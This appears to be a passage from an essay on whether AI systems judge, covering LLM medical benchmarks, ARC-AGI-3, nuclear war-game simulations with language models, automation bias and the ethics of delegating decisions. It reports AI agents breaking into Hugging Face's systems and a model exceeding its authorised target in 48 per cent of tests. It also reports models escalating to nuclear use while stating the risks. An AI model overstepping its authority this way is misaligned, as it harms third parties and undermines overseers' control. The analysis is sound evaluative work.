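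Handling a new case also involves judging how much a new fact should change one's mind, which script-concordance tests measure. Suppose you are considering a blood clot in the lung as the cause of a patient's chest pain, and then learn that she has just spent twelve hours on a plane. You have to say whether this makes a clot much more likely, slightly more likely, no more likely, or less likely. Your score reflects how closely your answers agree with those of a panel of experts, rather than a conventional answer key (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008, *Script Concordance Tests*).

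*Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* (2025) used 750 such questions to compare four language models with more than 1,500 students and doctors. GPT-4o scored highest among the models, with 63.6 per cent. The models matched or beat medical students in several of the exams, but did not do as well as senior residents or attending physicians. The researchers were surprised that o1-preview, which usually beats GPT-4o on medical tests, scored only 58.5 per cent. According to ICT&health's *Study: AI falls short in clinical reasoning despite exam success*, McCoy, who led the research, thinks models give trivial details too much weight and don't revise their conclusions when the facts change.

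Agreement with a panel is an imperfect measure of judgement, because a model that updated correctly when the experts did not would score lower. The specialists' ratings of MYCIN had the same weakness. All four models date from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about a model released in 2026.

Some newer evidence suggests that language models no longer depend so heavily on having seen a question before. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* (September 2026) found almost perfect scores on both freshly written and published questions, with no detectable difference. The remaining errors clustered in questions about combining probabilities and in areas where the science is still changing. Models from different companies also gave identical wrong answers to the hardest questions. Asking a second model is therefore a weaker check than it looks, and the same may have been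 true of Oko's many checks.

### Games without instructions

Medical questions can never be entirely new to a system trained on most of the medical literature. ARC-AGI-3, a test that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, uses material that no model should have been trained on. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to find out by experiment what the controls do and what the goal is, then reach the goal.

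*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people. The ratio is squared, so if the human baseline for a level is 10 actions and a model needs 100, it scores (10/100)², or 1 per cent. A program that tries every possible move may finish a level but will score close to zero. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from 3 September 2026, says that about 500 members of the public took the test and that people can solve every game.

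GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model at the time, scored 62.7 or 99.9 per cent, depending on which harness (software) passed information between it and the game. The table shows the model's results at four settings for how much it reasons before each move.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
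| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the conversation when it gets long. A person solving a puzzle would do worse if they forgot every thought between moves except what they had written down, but mainly because of their memory.

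ARC Prize prefers the Standard figure for comparing models from different companies, because they all play under the same conditions. For comparing a model with people, the Provider Adapter figure seems fairer to me, since the human players kept their memories. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* discusses a widely repeated comparison that wrongly mixes the two, setting 99.9 per cent for Astra against 7.8 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the Standard harness. OpenAI had already reported in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that preserving reasoning and condensing conversations made a large difference to GPT-5.6 Sol's scores. So the low scores earlier in the year were partly due to how memory was handled, and people who cited them as proof that language models cannot cope with novelty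 claimed too much.

With the Provider Adapter harness and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96 per cent of levels. In another setup, where it could write and run its own code, Astra faced a maze with guards and moving patrols. It wrote one program to find a route, others to model the fighting and the patrols, and one to compare its predictions with what happened in the game. That last program is a small example of what Smith called deferring to the world.

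This is the best evidence so far that a machine can handle a new case. It also answers part of Thompson's worry that nobody can test for the unexpected, because the games were new to the player even though the examiners knew them.

The test is still narrow. ARC Prize says that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike the real world, and it does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. Companies can also train models on similar games. A more important limit for the argument about judgement is that every player of ARC-AGI-3 knows from the start that the situation is unfamiliar. Astra had to learn a new scheme, but it did not have to notice, as Petrov did, that a familiar one had stopped fitting. A model could therefore be excellent at learning games and still apply a familiar scheme where it doesn't fit, for example by recommending a forehead cuff.

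### Language models as leaders in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) of King's College London had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. There were 21 two-player games, with a total of 329 turns. On each turn, both models wrote an assessment of the situation and a forecast of the opponent's next move. Each then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement, without seeing the other's choice. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

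At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, but only Gemini chose it deliberately. GPT-5.2 reached it twice through the game's accident rule, which occasionally replaced a player's action with a more aggressive one.

Deadlines seemed to change GPT-5.2's behaviour. In games without one, it was cautious and lost every time. In games with one, it won 75 per cent, and its typical peak of escalation rose from 175 to 900 on a scale where 1,000 is all-out war. Payne admits that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not be the whole cause. The result is still a reason not to assume that a model that shows restraint when it has plenty of time will also show it under pressure.

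The models often described a danger well and then ignored it. Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks" of escalation and threatened a strategic nuclear attack on the same turn. Gemini considered that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding a real strike, predicted restraint anyway, and lost when GPT-5.2 struck. Even if a language model can discuss whether a rule fits, its answer may not affect what it does. People can fail in the same way, as American officers did in June 1980 when they carried on with their procedures after recognising a false alarm.

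These games are not a forecast. Payne calls the scenarios "deliberately artificial" and notes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. Some players were told in their instructions that their opportunity might not come again, and the games had winners and losers, but nobody actually died. People also destroy cities without remorse when they play board games. No human players took part, so when Payne calls the rate of nuclear use high by historical standards, he is comparing a game with real crises. He cites Lamparth and colleagues (2024), who found language models more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, but they tested earlier models.

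A simulation can show how a model acts on a given set of instructions, but not how it would act if the weapons were real. Payne's games also didn't require models to decide whether an attack was happening at all, as Petrov and the American officers had to. The rule for accidents came closest, because an opponent saw the aggressive action without knowing that it was unintended, but that opponent had no second set of sensors to check. The study therefore gives evidence about how models choose between actions, but hardly any about whether they could recognise a false alarm.

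### Do current systems judge?

The best case that today's AI systems have judgement starts with the things they do that people expected machines to be unable to do. Dreyfus thought that a program could not pick out the relevant facts from an endless list, but language models now do this in long case histories, often better than physicians. Astra worked out the rules of games that nobody had explained to it and corrected its own mistakes. The failures on altered exam questions came from models of 2024 and early 2025, and scores fell the least for models that reasoned before answering. The doctors who took Kim's test failed on a third of the questions, and nobody concluded that doctors only react schematically. On this view, if judgement is an ability, people should accept the same evidence for it in machines as in themselves.

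The best argument that today's systems still react schematically is the kind of mistakes they still make. A doctor who misses a rare disease has usually weighed the evidence badly, whereas a model that looks for a bleed in a patient without a brain has completed a familiar pattern without considering the patient at all. Such mistakes are rare, but models make them with full confidence, and different models may make the same ones. On this view, models score well because they have learned a very large number of patterns, and they make absurd mistakes when a case doesn't fit those patterns. Their successes also come mostly from tests in which someone has already gathered the facts and asked a question that has an answer.

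I find the first case stronger on the narrow point that "schematic reaction" no longer describes the best language models in general. If they only completed familiar patterns, they should have done badly on ARC-AGI-3. The second case is right that they still react schematically some of the time, and no test described here shows how often a late-2026 model does so in ordinary work, when a routine case stops being routine without obvious warning. Somebody could repeat Bedi's and Kim's tests on current models, with more doctors for comparison. A good result would weaken the second case considerably, though it wouldn't show how the models perform outside an exam.

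None of this evidence bears on judgement as commitment, which involves answering for a decision. Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, but a game with nothing at stake cannot confirm that. OpenAI says users can delegate tasks to Astra with greater confidence in its "judgment", and supports this partly with a test of whether a model exceeds its authority when a task is difficult or impossible. The company built the test after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went beyond the authorised target in 48 per cent of cases, and Astra in none. Even if independent testers confirmed this result, it would show that Astra keeps within limits set by other people, which a device as simple as a thermostat can also do. If Astra gave a patient bad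 advice, the patient's family would still have to look for a person or a company to answer for it, as Lisa Ferguson did with British Gas.

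## When does a person catch a computer's mistake?

A person who is accountable for a decision won't necessarily notice when the machine is wrong. The American officers of June 1980 noticed within minutes, and Petrov noticed with much less evidence, but psychologists who were free to overrule a formula did worse than the formula alone. Circumstances seem to explain much of the difference. A person overseeing a machine has a good chance of correcting it if she has evidence that did not pass through it, enough time to look at that evidence, some idea of how often the machine errs, and permission to disbelieve it. Waiting must also do little enough harm that she can take the time to check.

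### Two kinds of sensor

Under an American missile-warning rule called dual phenomenology, officers treat an attack as confirmed only if two sensors that rely on different physical effects, normally a heat-sensing satellite and a radar, both detect it. The rule was already old when Hart and Goldwater described it in 1980. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, also finds it in a 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command, SAC's successor, though newer procedures may have replaced that document.

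The moon caused a false alarm on a radar in 1960, and sunlight caused one on a satellite in 1983, but probably neither would have set off both kinds of sensor. Some invented figures show how much it helps to require both to report an attack. Suppose a satellite and a radar each have one chance in 1,000 of reporting a false attack in any hour. If they never fail for a common reason, the chance that both do so in the same hour is one in a million. But if both reports pass through one computer that has one chance in 10,000 of adding a false attack to both, the chance of a false agreement rises about a hundredfold, to roughly one in 10,000, and better sensors would hardly reduce it.

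The American system of 1980 had a weakness of this kind. The radars that tracked land-based missiles sent their data only to NORAD, so the other command posts saw it only after NORAD's computers had processed it. Backup machines can also add faults. Borning gives the example of the first space shuttle, which carried four main computers running the same software and a fifth running a different system. A change meant to fix an earlier timing fault created a 1 in 67 chance that the computers would not synchronise when the crew switched them on, which delayed the launch.

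If two sensors each independently detect 95 per cent of real attacks, requiring both to agree lowers detection to about 90 per cent and delays confirmation until the slower one reports. Commanders who face short-range missiles on a battlefield have chosen differently, using what the 2011 instruction calls "assured" warning. Hayes explains that their staff report a launch as fast as possible and accept that more of the reports will be false. This makes sense if a false report sends soldiers into a shelter for ten minutes, but not if it could lead to a nuclear launch.

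### Thirty minutes

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. One from a submarine near the coast might take 10 to 15. Launch on warning is meant to get the land-based missiles out of their silos before the enemy's warheads arrive, so detection, decision and launch must all fit into this time. Blair (2019), a former launch officer, gives a schedule for an attack with land-based missiles in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*.

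| Minutes after the Russian launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | A satellite detects the heat of the engines |
| By 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence in the threat |
| 4 to 9 | If confidence is medium or high, staff notify the president and call the advisers they can reach |
| 9 to 10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the options |
| 10 to 15 | Ground radars detect the missiles, and the warning teams confirm the attack |
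| 10 to 17 | The president deliberates |
| 17 to 22 | The president gives the order, and the crews receive and authenticate it |
| 22 to 27 | The land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27 to 30 | Russian warheads begin to explode |

On this schedule, the president is already deliberating when the radars report. If they first detect the incoming missiles at minute 15, the president has two minutes to learn of it and decide. A president who took five more minutes to make sure would be too late to launch the silo-based missiles before the warheads landed. Waiting for dual phenomenology therefore uses up the same few minutes that launch on warning requires.

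Estimates of how long the president has to decide vary. In an interactive timeline from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, the president has two or three minutes at best to weigh the options. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) reports analysts' estimate of less than 10 minutes, and an issue brief on NTI's website quotes an upper limit of 12. The estimates probably differ in what they count as deciding, since a president may spend much of the time listening to a briefing.

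In November 1979, officers needed almost six minutes to conclude that the warning was false. By then, on Blair's schedule, staff would already be calling the president. The alarm of 3 June 1980 lasted longer than the whole flight of a land-based missile.

With more time, people can find a harmless explanation. *'Launch On Warning'* (Schaefer, 1981) recounts a 1975 incident in which something dazzled an American early-warning satellite over Siberia. The US military readily assumed that the Soviet Union had used a secret weapon against the satellite, but observers waited long enough to learn that the source was a large fire on a gas pipeline.

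The deadline depends on a policy choice as well as on the speed of missiles. In Blair's schedule, American submarines begin to launch at minute 35 to 40, after the first Russian warheads have exploded. A president who waits may therefore lose the missiles in silos but could still retaliate. The physicist Richard Garwin nevertheless favoured launch on warning as a deterrent. According to Schaefer, he admitted that his proposed safeguards would leave some chance of error, but thought the risk worth taking. Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, objected that only a "preprogrammed President" would have any part in the decision. In a critique published by the National Security Archive (2019), Carter administration officials similarly argued that policy should not force a president to decide within a few minutes, though they accepted that he could.

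### Why people stop checking

People may not check independent evidence even when it is readily available. Researchers on automation bias distinguish errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine gave no warning, from errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine although other evidence contradicts it.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick observed both kinds of error in an early laboratory study, *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students did a simplified flying task on a computer, which included watching some gauges. Half of them had a program that told them when a gauge needed attention. The researchers explained that the program could be wrong but that the gauges were always right. When the program missed an event, students using it responded 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for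 those without it. When the program gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time.

These students had independent evidence, and they knew the program could be wrong. But they were also steering and doing other tasks, and the program's main attraction was that it saved them from watching the gauges. A program saves much less work if someone has to check it constantly.

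Whether people catch a machine's mistakes also depends on how consistent its reliability has been. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993) had people supervise an automated engine monitor in a similar flight task. People caught 82 per cent of the failures the monitor missed when its reliability kept changing, but only 33 per cent when its reliability stayed constant. They apparently stop checking once they have formed an opinion of the machine, and a machine that almost never fails gives them no reason to change that opinion.

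The rare errors of a more reliable machine can therefore be harder to catch. Suppose a program handles 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. Its reviewer stays alert because errors are frequent, and catches 90 of them, so ten remain. Then the developers improve the program until it gets only one case in 1,000 wrong. The reviewer has relaxed and has a one-in-five chance of noticing that error, so on average 0.8 errors remain. Nearly all of this improvement comes from the program, and the reviewer now does very little. That is acceptable for household bills, but not if a single remaining error could start a war, or if people accepted the program only because somebody would be reviewing it.

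### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Researchers can measure how often doctors catch a machine's mistakes by planting some. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed a new AI product was suggesting the ratings, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were correct, to give the product credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

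| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the ratings right when the computer's suggestion was wrong. A hospital would presumably notice if a real product were wrong this often, so the figures are a poor guide to daily practice.

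A 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested whether training protects doctors from a language model's mistakes. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a model's answers critically. They had 75 minutes for six written cases and could choose to consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. About 70 per cent did, NEJM Clinician reports. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three cases. This group scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for the group with error-free advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. If it came entirely from the three altered cases, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower on average.

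The trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap may come from physicians missing out on correct advice rather than being misled by the errors. However, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnostic task with 223 health professionals in which wrong advice pushed accuracy well below the unaided level, which suggests that errors do cause harm. The same review reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify, and that adding an explanation to the advice doesn't reliably help and can increase trust in a wrong answer.

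General scepticism about AI may not help much either, since a doctor needs to know when a particular answer is likely to be wrong. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI system wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Most of the physicians gave those patients more doses and judged the drug more effective for them, whether or not they considered the AI reliable.

A 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a way to supply that knowledge. All 72 physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose advice again contained planted errors in three of six cases. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light signal based on ratings of the advice by three language models from different families. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others, though the plausible range was 1.4 to 13.9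 points.

This is encouraging, but the researchers had inserted the errors, so three other models had a good chance of spotting them. Models from different companies sometimes make the same error, and in that case the light might well be green.

Studies of doctors have found too little trust in computers as well as too much. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found over-reliance and related biases in ten of them, but also found clinicians who dismissed alerts or lost trust in a system after a few errors, even when it was performing as expected. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which a chatbot gathered information before the consultation. An analysis could not reliably distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't, which suggests that the doctors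 with help weren't simply copying it. However, the trial included no planted errors, so it did not directly test whether doctors would catch the chatbot's mistakes.

### When overruling the machine makes things worse

A reviewer can also overrule a correct answer. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed images of the ear on their own and then saw an AI system's recommendation. Their first diagnosis differed from the recommendation in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They accepted the recommendation in 395 of these, and their final diagnosis was right 95.9 per cent of the time. They rejected it in the other 104 and were right in only 31.7 per cent. The professors were harder to persuade than the junior doctors, but they too were wrong more often than right when they rejected the recommendation.

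Across all the assessments, clinicians corrected 384 errors after seeing the AI's diagnosis and made 46 new ones. They had committed to their own diagnosis before they saw the AI's. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, a study of face matching, recommends investigating this arrangement because early evidence suggests that it reduces over-reliance. It at least ensures that the person has looked at the image before the AI can influence her.

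Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The average loss was 0.23 standard deviations, which is fairly small, and results varied widely between experiments. When identifying fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. When classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent.

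As with hotels and birds, combinations of people and AI across the whole analysis tended to gain when people were better than the AI on their own and to lose when the AI was better. One likely reason is that people who are good at a task can tell which of the AI's answers are bad. Someone who can hardly recognise a fake review has no good way to decide when to overrule a program that is better at it.

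*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes the same problem in a 2024 trial of 50 American physicians. The median score was 76 per cent for physicians with access to a language model and 74 per cent for those without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it. As models improve, more medical tasks may become like the hotel reviews, and it will be harder to justify a human reviewer by her accuracy alone. She may still be the only person who has seen the patient, which gives her evidence that the model lacks.

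### Losing the skill to check

Even a good reviewer may get worse by relying on the machine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors in Poland who examine the bowel with a camera to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Their clinics had introduced an AI system that points out suspicious growths on the screen, but the doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared these unaided examinations with those done before the system arrived.

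The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of these patients before and 22.4 per cent afterwards. HMP Global Learning Network gives the plausible range for the drop as 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The rate was still lower after the researchers allowed for patients' age and sex.

This was an observational study, so something else may have changed at the clinics in the same months, such as the workload or the type of patient examined without AI. It would also be surprising if experienced doctors lost their skill so quickly, and they may instead have paid less attention once they were used to having help. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a report on a Norwegian trial, calls the evidence on this question scarce. It adds that recent studies in ordinary practice have cast doubt on how much the AI improves detection.

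The Polish study measured how well doctors work without the machine and did not test whether they catch its mistakes while using it. But a doctor who finds fewer growths unaided will probably also notice fewer of those the machine misses. If so, a hospital that relies on its doctors to catch the machine's mistakes is less protected a few months after installing it than on the first day.

### The Patriot shootings

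During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries operating under human supervision shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, a battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. The Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the battery's crew believed it was heading for them.

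The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found several causes. The computer's criteria for recognising such missiles covered weapons from all over the world and were too broad for Iraq. The transmitter that should have identified the Tornado as friendly was not working, probably because of a power failure. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had incomplete information about other aircraft in the area. They had about one minute to decide, and their training had focused on recognising threats, not spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

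The crew had very poor conditions for catching the computer's mistake. Their only evidence besides the flight path was the identification signal, and they would expect no signal from either a missile or a friendly aircraft with a broken transmitter. Waiting would have solved the problem, but the crew thought a missile was about to hit them, so waiting looked like the most dangerous thing they could do.

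On 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. The defence analyst Paul Scharre writes in *Army of None* (2018) that the Patriot units had put their launchers on standby after the first accident, so that nothing could fire without a further step. When a false ballistic missile track appeared on the screens, an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready, apparently intending to decide afterwards whether to fire. But the system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

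A task force of the Pentagon's Defense Science Board (2005) found that the Patriot was largely automatic and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. Such trust is reasonable in a heavy missile attack, which the designers had in mind. In Iraq, however, the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, and the Patriots engaged only nine enemy ballistic missiles. If the system had mistaken a friendly aircraft for a missile on just one sortie in 10,000, it would have reported about four false missiles along with the nine real ones, so nearly a third of the "missiles" would have been friendly aircraft. An operator who knew only the one-in-10,000 error rate would trust the system's missile identifications far too much.

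### Permission to disbelieve

Operators also learn what to believe from how their superiors define failure. Under the 2011 instruction that Hayes analyses, battlefield warning staff must cancel a false report at once with a new message, but failing to report a real launch counts as "mission failure". Staff under such rules will tend to report when in doubt, which suits a policy of fast warning. In peacetime an operator must take two separate actions to release a report, which guards against slips. In a crisis or war, the site commander may reduce this to one action, so the safeguard can disappear when a false report would do the most harm.

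SAC's duty officer, who was under a standing order to alert the bomber crews, had a similar problem in June 1980. Hart and Goldwater wanted the officers who assess an attack to be separate from those who respond to it. Everyone they questioned agreed, although hardly anyone had studied the matter formally. An officer whose only task is to find out what is happening has less reason to favour the answer that keeps his own forces safe.

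### The alarms that became famous

People caught all the famous nuclear false alarms, but a false alarm that nobody catches is recorded as something else, as the loss of the Tornado was.

The record is also too short to prove much. Three false alarms led to threat assessment conferences in 1979 and 1980, and Petrov's was a fourth. If people caught such alarms only 80 per cent of the time, they would still have a 41 per cent chance of catching all four. The record is therefore consistent with people missing one alarm in five, though one missed alarm would not necessarily have led to war.

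Collections of false alarms also leave out cases where a person wrongly disbelieved a machine. On the morning of 7 December 1941, two soldiers at a radar station on Oahu in Hawaii detected a very large group of aircraft approaching from the north and reported it. Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, who took the call, knew that American bombers were due from California that morning and told the soldiers not to worry about it. The aircraft were Japanese and on their way to Pearl Harbor. Like Petrov, Tyler explained away an implausible report using background knowledge that the equipment did not have, but his explanation, though sensible, was wrong.

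To test how well officers distinguish real attacks from false ones, a researcher would have to show them both without saying which was which. Military exercises don't normally do this. Under the 2011 instruction, staff begin their voice reports in an exercise by saying "exercise" three times, so everyone knows the attack is not real. Such labels make sense because an unlabelled drill could cause a false alarm like the one in November 1979. Even labelled drills can go wrong. Blair knew of one in which Strategic Command mistakenly passed on a practice launch order as a real one.

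## Which decisions should stay with people?

Even if such a test showed that a machine distinguished real attacks from false ones better than the officers did, Joseph Weizenbaum would still have objected to putting the machine in charge. His objection was moral, and it grew partly out of his experience with ELIZA, a program he wrote in the 1960s that imitated a psychotherapist. ELIZA looked for keywords in what a user typed and used them to form a reply (David M. Berry, *The Limits of Computation*, 2023). Weizenbaum was startled by how quickly people became emotionally involved with it. According to Fuchs-Kittowski (*Against the Power of Computers and the Destruction of Reason*, 2023), psychologists then suggested using it for real therapy. Weizenbaum called that cheating, because a therapist has to understand the client's particular situation.

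### Deciding and choosing

Weizenbaum's 1976 book distinguishes deciding from choosing. Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason* summarises deciding as a computation that a programmer can in principle write down. Choosing depends on judgement, which can take emotions into account and compare unlike things without first turning them into numbers.

A court clerk who checks whether an appeal arrived within 28 days is deciding, but a judge who weighs a prison sentence for burglary against its effect on the defendant's small children is choosing, because there is no common unit for comparing those considerations. A program could score both and add up the scores, but somebody would first have to set their relative weights.

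Dawes found that simple formulas combined different kinds of facts better than experts did. He could test this by comparing the predictions with what happened later. No such check can show whether a judge's sentence was just, so Dawes's results don't count against Weizenbaum on decisions like sentencing.

Weizenbaum accepted that a computer might sometimes reach the same verdict as a good judge. In a passage that *Judging Computation* quotes, he objected that it would "always and necessarily" do so "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". In the same passage he also argued that nobody yet knows how to make computers wise, so "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom". As the word "now" suggests, a better machine might overcome this second objection, which makes the moral claim depend on what machines can do. The first objection would apply to any machine,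 however good, but then Weizenbaum has to explain what is wrong with the basis when the verdict is right.

He had suggested one explanation in 1972. Berry quotes his warning that "no human is any longer responsible for 'what the machine says'", which leaves people no grounds to challenge the machine's decision. A defendant, by contrast, can demand reasons from a judge and appeal against them. This would be a good objection even to a very accurate machine, but a weaker one if the machine gave its reasons and a human court could overturn its verdict.

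### Moor's reply

Moor thought Weizenbaum had confused a lack of information with a lack of competence. A physician from abroad may treat the people of a village better than anyone who lives there, if she learns what she needs to know about them. Similarly, a computer may be very good at deciding how to treat an infection even though it never has one.

Moor also separated the ability to make a decision from the power to make it. Many people may have the ability to make a US president's decisions, but only one person at a time has the power. People can give a computer this power too, and Moor thought they should first examine its competence. If a decision has a clear standard of success, such as which horse will win a race, the computer's record is enough to judge it by. If the standard is "fuzzy", such as what grade an essay deserves, people also have to examine the computer's reasons. His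 example was MYCIN, which could be assessed even though experts disagreed about the right treatment, because a physician could check the rules behind its advice.

Checking a system's explanation works less well for today's language models. MYCIN displayed the rules it had actually used, but a language model can write an excellent justification that has little to do with how it reached its answer. In Payne's war games, models described a danger clearly and then acted as if it did not exist.

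Moor considered three rules that might limit what computers decide, and rejected all of them:

| Proposed rule | Moor's counterexample |
|---|---|
| Computers should never make decisions that people want to make | People may want to make medical decisions that a computer would make far better, at a great saving in lives |
| Computers should never make decisions that people make more competently | Some work, such as prolonged space travel, is so dangerous or boring that sparing people from it may justify somewhat worse decisions |
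| Computers should never make decisions that people cannot override | Computers might drive much more safely than people, while accidents soared whenever people overrode them |

The third counterexample opposes the conclusion that people must always keep the power to reject a machine's advice. It depends on an assumption about the accident rate that would need evidence from real cars. But if the assumption were true, insisting on an override on principle would mean accepting deaths.

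Moor thought people should reserve only the setting of basic goals and values, and their order of priority, for themselves. He thought this would hardly restrict computers, since people rarely change their basic goals. Johnson (2025) disagrees, arguing in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'* that people cannot keep the choice of values away from computers, because values are intertwined with the decisions computers make.

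MYCIN is evidence for her view. Its experts gave *Pseudomonas* extra weight in patients with burns, so a number that looked like evidence included a judgement about which mistakes matter most. Similarly, a hospital that sets the alarm threshold of a sepsis program is deciding how many false alarms to accept for each extra case detected. A defender of Moor can point out that people chose both numbers, but training may set such priorities in a learned system without anyone having discussed them. Reserving basic values for people would therefore mean checking many settings that appear to be technical.

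### Who answers for the decision?

According to *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (Blog of the APA, 2023), a slide in a 1979 IBM presentation contained the argument that a computer can never be held accountable and must therefore never make a management decision. This conclusion also requires the premise that whoever makes a decision must answer for it. Organisations often separate these roles. British Gas, for example, had to answer for letters that no employee had decided to send.

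Moor argues more carefully. He agrees that nobody can sue a computer, and concludes that people have a continuing responsibility to find out how competent it is and why they should use it in place of a person. He fears that economic pressure will discourage them from asking. He gives the example of a company that announces that "the computer" has decided on layoffs, when the computer has only listed the 20 per cent of employees with the least seniority.

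The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers* makes an argument that does not depend on how competent computers are. It grants that computers might not make morally worse decisions, but argues that their decisions are fundamentally different in kind. Someone harmed by a moral agent can say that the agent has wronged them. A computer that has never felt pain cannot understand why torture is wrong, so it cannot wrong anyone in that sense.

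This seems a real loss in a criminal court, where the accused is entitled to have a person take their case seriously, but it matters less when a laboratory machine measures potassium in blood. The argument also doesn't settle how much accuracy people should give up to have a decision-maker who can wrong them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* raises the question of whether letting a computer make decisions is negligent, but refusing to let it could be negligent too.

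### A diagnosis and a launch

In a hypothetical example, 100,000 patients arrive at hospitals each year with a dangerous infection. Doctors miss it in 10 per cent of them, a program would miss it in 8 per cent, and one in twenty missed patients dies as a result. If the hospitals refuse to use the program, doctors miss 2,000 more infections than it would have, and 100 more people die, whose families would find little consolation in knowing that a human made the decision.

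Weizenbaum's distinction does not require hospitals to refuse a diagnostic program. Identifying a bacterium is mostly deciding, while a frail patient of ninety and her doctor must choose whether she should undergo a painful treatment. Diagnosis also meets Moor's conditions fairly well. Later tests often show whether the answer was right, a doctor can change the antibiotic, and a hospital can measure the program's errors and withdraw it. The hospital and the manufacturer can be held responsible for harm. But meningitis can kill before the laboratory reports, and one program may repeat the same mistake in every hospital that uses it. These risks are reasons to introduce the program gradually, but they don't justify a permanent ban.

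A nuclear launch is different in nearly every respect. Nobody can recall the missiles, and nobody can test an automatic launch system against a real attack beforehand. Designers could make the system explain its reasons, but people would have only minutes to examine them. If it made a mistake, the courts that could hold someone responsible might not survive.

Refusing to use the better machine here also gives up less than it seems to. Retaliation doesn't stop warheads that are already on their way. It may destroy weapons the enemy has held back, and the prospect of it may deter an attack, but submarines that can fire after an attack already provide much of that deterrence. Garwin and others who favour launch on warning would say that refusing gives up more.

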